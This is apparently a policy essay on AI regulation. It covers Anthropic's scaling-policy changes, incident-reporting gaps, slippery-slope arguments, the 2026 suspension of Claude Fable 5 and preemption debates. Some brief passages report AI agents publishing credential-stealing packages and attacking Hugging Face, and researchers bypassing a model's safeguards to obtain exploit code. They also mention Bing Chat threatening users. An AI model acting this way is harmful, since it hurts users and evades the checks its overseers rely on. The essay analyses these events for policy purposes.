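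People disagree about how much Anthropic had promised. Since the policy's second version, a footnote had allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter thought it would be odd to read a promise to delay "if needed" as applying only when others delayed too. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct it.

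The charge of safety-washing therefore fits the old policy better than the decision to abandon it. A company that openly withdraws a promise gives the public more accurate information, although it may make people less safe. Before February 2026, anyone who had missed the footnote had more confidence in Anthropic than the policy's text justified. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to promise less, without publishing more about their risks in return.

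### Incidents that went unreported

Silence can also give false assurance, if the public assumes that no reports means no incidents. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of Ruby software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to European regulators, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, though it told both them and the public about its models' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI has also not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

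OpenAI may not have broken the law. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so stolen passwords might not count. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines don't bind companies or courts. The duty to report serious incidents also may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI never intended to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, and the duty probably arose because a model it did release also took part.

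California's SB 53 has similar gaps, since three of its four categories of incident require physical harm. The Institute for Law & AI wants both regimes to also cover some near misses. Until they do, a developer can truthfully say it has reported every incident the law requires while leaving out events most people would want to know about. Offering that statement as proof that the developer's models are under control would be safety-washing.

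### What published promises achieve

Critics can accuse a company of weakening its safety commitments only if it has published specific ones. Anthropic's first policy required safety tests every three months. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had completed one round three days late, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The lapses were minor and Anthropic reported them itself, but if it had only promised to test regularly, it would have had nothing to report. The company then changed the interval to six months, which made another breach less likely.

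Promises can also become law. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic, and say that these frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic claims credit for this. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of its critics, also accepts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy led OpenAI and DeepMind to write frameworks and contributed an idea to the state laws, even though he thinks Anthropic is now "basically giving up on hard commitments".

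Making promises legally binding gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking them. Anthropic now has a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. If a company puts modest promises in the legally enforced document and ambitious ones elsewhere, readers could easily think the ambitious ones are binding too.

Changes in internal practice are the hardest effect to verify. Anthropic says it developed better filters against chemical and biological weapons because its policy required them before it could release more capable models. Mowshowitz agrees that the policy produced "modestly" stronger safeguards. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have built without the policy, and it might have built filters anyway to protect its reputation. Still, the policy specified the safeguard before Anthropic needed it, and Anthropic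 then implemented it at some cost. Nobody has shown that much for most of the 2023 commitments.

### Telling a weak promise from an empty one

Signing a safety pledge is weak evidence that a company is sincere if insincere companies would sign it too. Suppose that half of all AI companies are sincere about safety, and that 90% of the sincere ones and 80% of the others would sign a vague pledge. A signature then raises the probability that a company is sincere from 50% to only 53%. If a stricter pledge, with outside checks and a large penalty for breaking it, would attract 60% of sincere companies and 10% of the others, signing it would raise the probability to 86%.

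A weak promise can still be real. It is more likely to be real if it specifies the event that triggers action, lets outsiders check compliance, sets a penalty for breaking it, and has already made the company do something it would rather not have done.

| | 2023 White House commitments | Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | Anthropic's policy since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific trigger | Almost none | Detailed up to ASL-3, mostly undefined above it | Set for the next capability thresholds |
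| Outside verification | None | Yearly review of procedures | The same, plus review of risk reports in limited cases |
| Penalty within the promise itself | None | None | None |
| A case where it bound | None established | ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Too early to tell |

Anthropic's old policy was therefore weak but not empty. The May 2025 safeguards would be better evidence of that if Anthropic had delayed a profitable release to install them, or if it had not narrowed the security standard that month. A good test of the new policy will be whether outside reviewers ever publish a conclusion that the company dislikes. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports, so this could happen even when management doesn't want a review.

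Wang and colleagues recommend similar standards for governments that ask for promises: precise wording, different commitments for different kinds of company, and a public report after, say, six months on what each signatory has done. The Trump administration's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order from June 2026, did not meet the last of these standards. The framework was still confidential on September 9, so outsiders couldn't tell whether companies were keeping to its terms. That day, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to ask the president to publish it.

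Later that month, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). The auditor could provide the outside verification that the 2023 commitments lacked, if the companies' promises are precise enough for an auditor to find a breach. But the accord has no legal force, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk only embarrassment if someone published the audit.

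## Whether cheap first steps lead to costly later ones

A voluntary accord costs almost nothing to sign, and a disclosure rule costs a large developer little to obey. Either could still prove expensive because of what comes after it. People who worry about this often speak of lock-in, meaning that a rule or institution is hard to undo, but they may have any of three problems in mind:

- **A rule outlives its reason.** In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to control home taping on digital recorders. Winter and Bullock point out that the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once, yet it remains law.
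- **An institution or power invites wider use.** A government office that tests models for hacking ability could later test them for political bias, and a voluntary test could become a condition of release.
- **Supporters spend political capital on a weak measure.** Legislators who have passed a transparency rule may feel that they have dealt with AI, or may have given up something valuable to get it.

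An expiry date helps with an obsolete rule, but it can't help a campaigner who has already traded away a stronger law.

There are good reasons to expect AI rules to last. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, as Winter and Bullock note, so it can't be counted on to correct a mistake quickly. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early choices can create "enduring path dependencies", citing the foundations of the internet. But Colorado's 2024 AI Act proved easy to change. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the state replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker law based on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against the original. The 2024 law had not yet taken effect, though, so companies and officials had not organised their work around it.

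### What makes a slippery slope credible

Opponents of a cheap measure often call it the start of a slippery slope. Their argument has four premises:

1. Adopting the measure makes a harsher one more likely than it would otherwise be.
2. The harsher measure would do more harm than good.
3. The added risk of the harsher measure outweighs the good that the cheap one does.
4. No limit written into the cheap measure would reduce that risk enough.

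If all four are true, a government should reject the cheap measure even if it is harmless in itself.

The argument that one measure will lead to another is only as strong as its explanation of how. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh described several ways this can happen in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Harvard Law Review, 2003). A measure can make the next one cheaper, as street cameras do for a face-recognition network. It can change attitudes, because some people take the existence of a law as evidence that what it restricts is dangerous. It can strengthen a group that will lobby for more. A series of changes can also pass because each is too small for voters to resist, even though they would have rejected all of them together.

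All of these are possible with AI. A government that has built a testing laboratory can introduce licensing more cheaply, and firms that earn their living from mandatory audits will probably ask for more of them. But someone who makes the argument still has to estimate how much the risk rises. The expected harm from the slope is

[P(B | A) − P(B | no A)] × H

where A is the cheap measure, B is the harsher one, and H is the net harm that B would do. If a crisis would produce B anyway, the difference in brackets may be close to zero.

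Even a fairly small chance that a modest rule leads to a stricter one can more than double the probability of severe risk needed to justify the modest rule. In the earlier worked example, the disclosure rule was worth +30 units if AI poses a severe risk and −2 if the risk is mild, while licensing was worth +50 and −40. Suppose that passing the disclosure rule creates a 10% chance that licensing will replace it, and that doing nothing creates none. The rule's expected value becomes +32 in the severe case and −5.8 in the mild one, so it beats inaction only if the probability of severe risk is above about 15%, instead of 6.25%.

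### Kapoor and Narayanan on extraordinary interventions

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call an AI intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens toolmakers instead of the people who misuse the tools, and relies on unilateral authority, such as an emergency declaration or executive order. They think an intervention needs a better justification the more of these features it has.

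They also explain why restrictions might escalate. If a government tries to keep a dangerous capability from spreading, rivals will develop the same capability within months. The government must then either give up or extend its controls to open-weight models, then to ordinary access to hosted ones, and finally to licences for each release. This is plausible for measures that try to contain a capability. But a duty to report incidents still works when a foreign company catches up, so it doesn't create the same pressure to add restrictions.

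Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who proposes an extraordinary intervention to name its limits, such as whether they would restrict open-weight models, require approval for every release, or control where AI researchers may travel. If someone can't answer, Kapoor and Narayanan think it reasonable to expect that person's demands to keep growing. The request is fair and takes little effort to answer, but the answer won't bind a future legislature, and a sincere person may not know in advance what a much more capable model would justify.

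The historical cases in the essay are mixed evidence that cheap first steps lead to costly later ones. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

The government's limits on encryption also weakened over time, although officials had proposed going further, with backdoors that would have let them read private communications. The limits still did damage after courts and officials rolled them back. Software companies had built deliberately weak encryption into their products to satisfy the export limits, and many web servers still supported it in 2015, about 15 years after the government relaxed the limits. That year, researchers showed that attackers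 could force some browsers to use it. Encryption is therefore a better example of a restriction that did lasting harm than of a mild measure that grew into a harsh one.

The history of dynamite is closer to a true slippery slope. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that terrorism after dynamite's invention led to growing FBI surveillance. But they also say society accepted this expansion, and someone who thinks the surveillance was worthwhile would reject the argument's second premise.

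### The executive order and Claude Fable 5

By June 2026, the US government had been testing some frontier models by agreement with their developers for nearly two years. That month it set up a formal review and then forced a model off the market. The order of events makes it doubtful that the earlier steps led to the later ones, though the sequence looks like a slippery slope.

Officials considered a stricter option before the formal review existed. In early May, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about hacking, the administration discussed requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to drug approval, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to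 Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that Trump withdrew one version of an order amid concerns that it could make American AI less competitive. He signed a voluntary version on June 2.

Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The section that creates the review includes a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence. The order sets deadlines for building the system but no date for reviewing or ending it.

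Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, said the order was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime", Transformer reported. This is Volokh's first mechanism, since an agency that already has a test, a threshold and trained staff can start licensing more cheaply. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) also says the framework could be a foundation for more substantial oversight. Others thought the law would prevent this. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software company Black Duck called voluntary review "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress" in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*.

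On June 12, ten days after the order, the government used a different power, export controls, to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

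Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the suspension of Fable 5 to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the exploit test with eight other models, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do the same. This evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a financial interest because it lost sales. But according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern, so outsiders have little evidence to check Anthropic's account against.

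The suspension had all three features of an extraordinary intervention, but the June 2 order did not make it possible. Export controls are much older than the order, and the warning came from Amazon, not from the new review. Hogue-Spears may be right that the president can't force a developer to submit a model for testing, but the government didn't need that power to make a model unavailable. Fear of Mythos-like hacking ability is also a good explanation for both the review and the suspension, so we can't infer that one led to the other.

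However, the suspension may have made Anthropic's cooperation with the government less voluntary. By the time Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had promised the government wider early access to its most capable models and safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and a significant amount of computing power. Some of these commitments continued existing work, but losing its newest models for almost three weeks gave Anthropic a strong reason to offer them. After the controls ended, the filter that Anthropic had added to satisfy the government also blocked more of users' harmless coding requests.

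Mandatory review had not followed by autumn. In October, The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reported that the Trump administration had so far rejected calls for more oversight. Congress was more interested in it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. If the bill passes, critics will be able to point to a full sequence from voluntary tests to a power to stop releases. They would still have to show that the tests did more to bring about the law than the summer's AI-led break-ins.

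### What happens without preparation

Winter and Bullock think doing nothing is the larger danger. A government that has no expertise when a crisis arrives may regulate in a hurry, and so more harshly and less competently than it would with better information. They accept that giving regulators a hammer might lead them to "hallucinate nails", but want elected officials to guard against this. They do not propose wider emergency powers, because a government can use them against companies that annoy it.

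If they are right, the first step makes costly later ones less likely. Suppose an unprepared government has a 20% chance of introducing licensing in a panic, and the disclosure rule reduces this to 10%. In the worked example, inaction is then worth +10 in the severe future and −8 in the mild one, compared with +32 and −5.8 for the rule. On average, the rule would leave society better off than inaction in both futures, even if the risk proved small. The dispute therefore depends on whether preparation makes harsh regulation more or less likely, which nobody has measured.

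The Fable 5 case gives some support to both sides. The government acted on a finding that Anthropic considered minor, and the industry had no agreed scale for rating the severity of such findings. A shared scale might have prevented the suspension. But the government already had relevant expertise, which is of limited use if one office can act without consulting the office that has it. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards before release, and researchers at the government's own AI testing centre later agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

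### Pre-emption as the price of a federal law

Safety campaigners have a different fear, that modest laws use up the demand for stronger ones. State laws so far offer little evidence of this. California dropped audits from SB 53, but Illinois required them a year later, and the federal draft of June 2026 would make the audit requirements stricter. California's governor had also vetoed a stronger bill before he signed SB 53, so it isn't clear that SB 53 replaced a stronger law he would have signed. Still, nobody can observe what legislators would have done without SB 53.

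An opponent of regulation could call the same sequence a slippery slope from disclosure to audits. Campaigners and opponents would then agree that modest laws make stronger ones more likely, and disagree only about whether that is bad.

In Congress, the price of a stronger law has usually been pre-emption, under which federal law overrides state law. The main proposals have asked the states to give up different amounts:

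| Proposal | Federal rules offered | What states would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, June 2025 | None | Almost all power to regulate AI, for ten years |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Published safety plans, audits every six months, $300 million for the testing centre over three years | Laws on AI development, for three years |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Testing, independent evaluation, power to seek a court order against a dangerous model | Some laws on risk disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
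| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Wider incident reporting, plus disclosure and audits when AI helps build new AI | Only laws weaker than the federal one |

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Winter and Bullock objected that the moratorium would have eliminated the states' second-best rules without replacing them. They prefer that Congress settle each federal rule first and override only the state laws that conflict with it.

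The June draft split the safety movement. According to Transformer, the analyst Anton Leicht argued that the draft would start building urgently needed federal institutions, and that waiting for a better offer would waste time. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups opposed the draft. If it passed, states could no longer strengthen their frontier safety rules, and Congress had not yet passed any of its own.

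The concessions required have shrunk since then, partly because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that Representative Trahan may advance her revision without her Republican co-author. The state laws probably helped too, because companies want Congress to override them. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said of pre-emption that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets" (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). So the modest state laws may have added to safety campaigners' political influence instead of using it up.

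### Expiry dates, narrow powers and reviews

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the June draft would have ended the transparency and audit duties after three years, together with the broadest limits on state laws. An expiry date would limit the loss if AI proved harmless or the rules became obsolete. But a useful rule might also lapse just because Congress was deadlocked, and three years is a long time for a state to wait if the federal rule is failing. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, called three years "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

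Sunset clauses also don't guarantee that lawmakers will seriously reconsider a measure. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. By then, agencies had built their work around the powers and could argue that losing them would be dangerous. A sunset clause in an AI law would work better if the law also required officials to publish what they had found, how many releases they had delayed and for how long.

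Narrow mandates limit what officials can do from the start. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other department or official could suspend the model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*.

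Anthropic's draft bill meets Kapoor and Narayanan's demand for limits more fully than the June order does. The order's ban on licensing applies only to the section that contains it, so the government could still use export controls against Fable 5. Under the draft, officials would have had to convince a judge that the flaws in the Amazon report threatened an imminent catastrophe. But The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that the draft comes from a company it would regulate. Anthropic would benefit from a threshold that the government can seldom meet. The government might never meet it for a model that made smaller attacks much more common.

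A review date is the weakest of these safeguards because the rule stays in force if nobody acts on the review. It is also the least burdensome, and it would suit the June order well. The president could require a yearly public report on whether the 30-day access period had revealed flaws that developers missed, and whether companies that declined to take part had suffered for it.

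## Can any AI safety measure be truly no-regret?

Even a yearly public report takes up officials' time. A sceptic can turn small costs like this into a general argument:

1. Every AI safety measure uses scarce money, attention or authority.
2. For every measure, there is some credible future in which that use does net harm.
3. A no-regret measure has no such future.
4. Therefore no AI safety measure is no-regret.

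Premise 3 is the definition of "no-regret", so the conclusion follows if the other two premises are true. Premise 1 is true but gives the sceptic little support, because a measure can have a cost without doing net harm. Winter and Bullock suggest, for example, that officials could confirm that AI companies may share certain kinds of safety information without breaking competition law. Writing the guidance might take a few lawyers a few weeks, but it could still be worth the effort, just as insulating a house can be worth the money. The argument therefore depends on premise 2, and on what makes a future credible.

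### Which futures count

If "credible" only means "conceivable", premise 2 is true of everything. Someone can insulate a house that burns down a week later, for example. Insulation can still count as no-regret if it saves money on average, because people don't treat each possible accident as a separate future. A useful test for AI safety measures should likewise define each future by the matter in dispute, such as how dangerous advanced AI is, and average a measure's results over the accidents that could happen in that future.

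*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical study of decisions under deep uncertainty, describes how analysts choose which futures to consider in practice. In its main example, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and both together. They used data and theory to limit each uncertain quantity to a plausible range, then used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 combinations of values to represent all those within the ranges. In each of these scenarios, they compared every policy with the one that did best. The method's last step is to search the full range for futures where the favoured policy fails.

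AI analysts have much less data to narrow the ranges. Nobody has evidence that rules out a future where AI poses almost no catastrophic risk. In that future, a measure whose only benefit is to prevent an AI catastrophe does net harm equal to its cost. The sceptic is therefore right about many measures, but not about those that would bring enough other benefits to justify their costs even in that future.

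A measure also fails the no-regret standard if it would be regretted in just one possible future, however unlikely. Mogensen and Thorstad criticise some decision rules for a similar fault, because the most extreme probability estimates determine the choice. This is a good reason for governments not to insist on no-regret measures, but a measure that fails the test still shouldn't be called no-regret.

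### The cost of waiting

The sceptic also has to choose a baseline. If they compare a measure with the best available alternative, as Robalino and Lempert's study does, premise 2 is almost always true, because in some future the money would have done more good elsewhere. But doing nothing also fails this test, since it is far from the best option if AI is dangerous. If the baseline is inaction, then inaction passes, but only because an option can't be worse than itself. Either way, the argument gives no reason to prefer doing nothing. Tokson similarly says that Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to restrictions based on controversial beliefs would, if taken seriously, invalidate a large share of existing law.

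Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that waiting for better evidence can make it harder to get. Developers choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could later use in court. Some evidence arrives too late to help. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

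Casper and colleagues separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on releasing certain models is substantive, while a duty to register a model or document its risks is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but they think it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

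They support this with the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, where industries used calls for more research to delay regulation long past the point when it was needed. Early regulation can also do damage. Winter and Bullock cite nuclear power, where they think heavy regulation kept out clean energy and so probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. This example is compatible with Casper and colleagues' distinction, however, because rules that make power plants too expensive to build do much more than collect information.

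Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they call the downside of registering large models "practically negligible". They compare some unnecessary paperwork with the whole list of harms AI might cause. They should compare it with the harm registration would prevent, which could also be small. They also leave out downsides other than paperwork, such as leaks and false assurance.

A better defence of process rules is that evidence is valuable whether it suggests danger or safety. Suppose a reporting rule costs $1 million a year for ten years. It breaks even if its evidence has a 1% chance of preventing a $1 billion mistake. That mistake could be either missing a danger or passing an unnecessary licensing law, so the rule could pay for itself even if AI proved harmless. But the evidence must be clear enough to change a decision, and Anthropic's biology trials show that expensive tests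 can produce ambiguous results.

### The climber and the chalk

The sceptical argument treats safety measures as a possible waste of resources. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, raise the more disturbing possibility that safety measures could make an AI disaster worse. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so a friend who wants her to survive should refuse. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

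1. A serious AI safety failure will happen. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide AI safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues offer this argument as a puzzle and challenge anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't extend the argument to most everyday precautions. Sterilising a scalpel, for instance, does not make scalpels more dangerous over time.

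Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that all safety systems depend on fallible people and devices. They also argue that near-perfect safety is harder to achieve than destruction because it requires precision, much as hitting the centre of a dartboard is far harder than hitting the board. They add that even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI was powerful enough.

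But a small yearly risk does not make failure certain if the risk keeps falling fast enough. If the chance of failure stays at 10% a year, a failure within 50 years is more than 99% likely. If it starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance that AI ever fails is about 19%. Suppose an early failure is certain without safety measures and does 10 units of harm, while a failure with them would do 50. Safety measures are then worthwhile if they reduce the chance of failure below 20%. Nobody knows whether AI risk can fall that fast, but the first premise assumes it can't.

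Supporters of mitigation accept that AI will fail and want to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as antiviral drugs against a virus spread by an AI system, unless it encourages faster development. But they doubt that mitigation could keep up with increasingly powerful AI. They also warn that it could make the timing of failures more variable, which is harmful if each year of delay adds more damage than the last. For example, if damage equals the square of the number of years before a failure, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of harm. An even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 has the same average date but an average harm of (25 + 225)/2 = 125. This effect would weaken or reverse if damage levelled off, though Cappelen and colleagues think damage may have no upper limit.

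The last group of replies, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, concerns what happens after the first failure. People might learn from a serious accident, or AI's benefits might outweigh even a final catastrophe. Some early disasters might also be worth preventing whatever comes later. Suppose a terrorist is certain to destroy a town of 30,000 people and a city of 400,000, and we can only save a village of 2,000 that he plans to attack first. Saving the village makes his first successful attack larger, but it still saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues agree that we should save it, but reply that AI is different because no later disaster is certain and an early one might lead people to take precautions. They also reject the hope of learning from accidents, on the grounds that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb.

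That last reply doesn't account for a difference between climbers and AI developers. A climber who falls has to start again from the ground, but after an accident developers still have their chips, their methods and usually the model, so they resume from about where they left off. Withholding safety measures therefore limits the severity of later accidents only if the first one stops or slows development. It might, but then the argument depends on how governments and companies respond.

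The argument still identifies a real way for a supposedly harmless measure to backfire. A safety test that makes investors more confident without making the model much safer could speed up development and lead to a worse failure. If Cappelen and colleagues are right, governments should try to stop AI from becoming more powerful rather than leave it alone. The policies they mention include bans on some research and restrictions on hardware.

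### Effects that nobody can foresee

A measure that helps for ten years might do harm in fifty, and the phrase "every credible future" sets no time limit. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, asks whether anyone can tell which of two actions will have better consequences over all time. Someone who helps an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. The delay can change which children they later conceive, and so everything those children and their descendants do.

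These effects do not fade, and Greaves argues that they are unlikely to cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to be good or bad, and all are the same size, the typical size of their total grows with the square root of their number, so a hundred times as many effects make the total about ten times as large. In hindsight, the unforeseen results of almost any AI law could outweigh the ones lawmakers intended.

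Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance usually needn't affect our decisions. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The two possibilities cancel out in the expected value, even though the actual effects will not. The same reasoning lets us ignore the sceptic's most far-fetched futures. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes Greaves's distinction between these simple cases and more complex ones, and concludes that the problem is worse than she believes.

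In complex cases, we have reasons to expect systematic effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, but they may also change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. AI safety measures often raise the same problem. A government testing centre might stop a dangerous release, but it might also help a later government control what AI systems may tell people.

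Greaves explores the idea that someone in this position should consider a range of probabilities. Suppose a testing centre is worth +10 units if later governments use it well and −10 if they abuse it, and the evidence only shows that the chance p of good use is between 40% and 70%. Its expected value is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

which runs from −2 to +4. Under a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some other option does better on every estimate in the range, so the government may fund the centre or not. Under a restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no other option does better on any estimate, so funding the centre and not funding it are both forbidden. Neither rule favours inaction.

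Complex cluelessness is a serious problem for anyone who claims that a measure will never cause regret. An advocate can instead claim only that it will cause no regret over, say, the next ten years. Four popular measures are worth testing against this narrower claim.

### Whistleblower protection

Whistleblower laws forbid companies from punishing employees who report dangers. Companies bear most of the cost, including the cost of frivolous lawsuits, which Winter and Bullock concede are a drawback.

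If AI risk is small, the benefit of a whistleblower law depends on what it adds to existing protections. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that California already protects employees who report violations of any law. SB 53 also protects reports of catastrophic risks, but only by employees responsible for assessing or managing them. A broader law would therefore mostly add protection for other staff and for reports of dangers that break no law. If it covered only catastrophic risks and these proved negligible, companies would still have to defend lawsuits and the public would gain almost nothing.

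The measure does better if it covers ordinary dangers. Bullock and Arnold recommend protecting anyone who reasonably believes that they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". That could include a faulty AI system in hospitals. If the law led to five frivolous lawsuits a year at $200,000 each, it would break even by preventing one $100 million accident in a century. Preventing one seems likely enough to make this one of the strongest candidates for a no-regret measure.

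Bad drafting could still make the law backfire. Bullock and Arnold commented on an early version of a report for California's governor, which seemed to protect reports about lawful conduct only when the company had broken its own policies. A company could then have reduced its exposure by writing weaker policies. Overly broad protection could also help employees take trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold suggest a secure government hotline or office for reports, which would reduce the danger of leaks but increase public spending.

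### A government testing centre

Taxpayers would pay for the expanded Center for AI Standards and Innovation that Fist and colleagues propose. It would have 184 staff and cost $84 million a year, about 25 cents per US resident. If AI risk is small, the centre could still find ordinary security flaws and help other agencies avoid AI systems that don't work. Convincing evidence that the risk is small would also be valuable, because Congress could then drop unnecessary rules.

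These benefits might cover the cost, but nobody has shown that they would. If another public programme could prevent one death for every $10 million, the same budget would prevent eight deaths a year. The testing centre might well be better than doing nothing but still a poor use of the money.

Skilled people may be scarcer than money. Winter and Bullock say private pay for AI experts can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. If the centre hired from independent safety groups, the country would gain some government expertise but lose outside scrutiny. The centre could also do harm by approving a dangerous model based on a weak test, or by acquiring powers that later officials misuse.

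Winter and Bullock's argument for spending almost without limit on preparation would equally justify such spending on pandemics, nuclear war and every other threat with comparable stakes. No government could afford all of that, so governments have to compare what spending on each threat would achieve.

### Early warning of outbreaks

Fist and colleagues also want the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to spend $80 million a year on a pathogen early-warning system. The system would add metagenomic sequencing to existing tests of travellers, wastewater and patients. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a pathogen that nobody was looking for.

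Taxpayers would pay for this system too, but its value depends much less on AI. Experts dispute whether AI will help novices make biological weapons, and Fist and colleagues report no significant measured effect as of mid-2025. Natural outbreaks will occur in any case. If a severe pandemic would cost the United States $5 trillion and has a 1% chance of starting in any year, the expected loss is $50 billion a year. The system would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by 0.16%.

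False alarms are the most obvious way for the system to backfire. If a false alarm caused $1 billion of unnecessary disruption once every ten years, it would add an average of $100 million a year in costs, more than the system itself costs. The system would then have to reduce the expected loss by 0.36% to break even, which still seems achievable. It would fail if officials received warnings but had no plan, staff or supplies to act on them. The samples could also raise privacy concerns if anyone could trace them to individuals.

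If the response is competent, early warning is probably no-regret compared with doing nothing, even without counting the AI disasters it prevents. This is enough to refute the sceptic's general conclusion. Spending the $80 million on extra vaccines or cleaner indoor air might still save more lives.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make custom DNA for laboratories can screen orders by checking both the customer and the requested sequence for signs of danger. Some attackers could design a weapon without AI, so screening has some value even if AI adds little to the danger. That value is harder to estimate than the value of early warning, because deliberate biological attacks are rarer than natural outbreaks.

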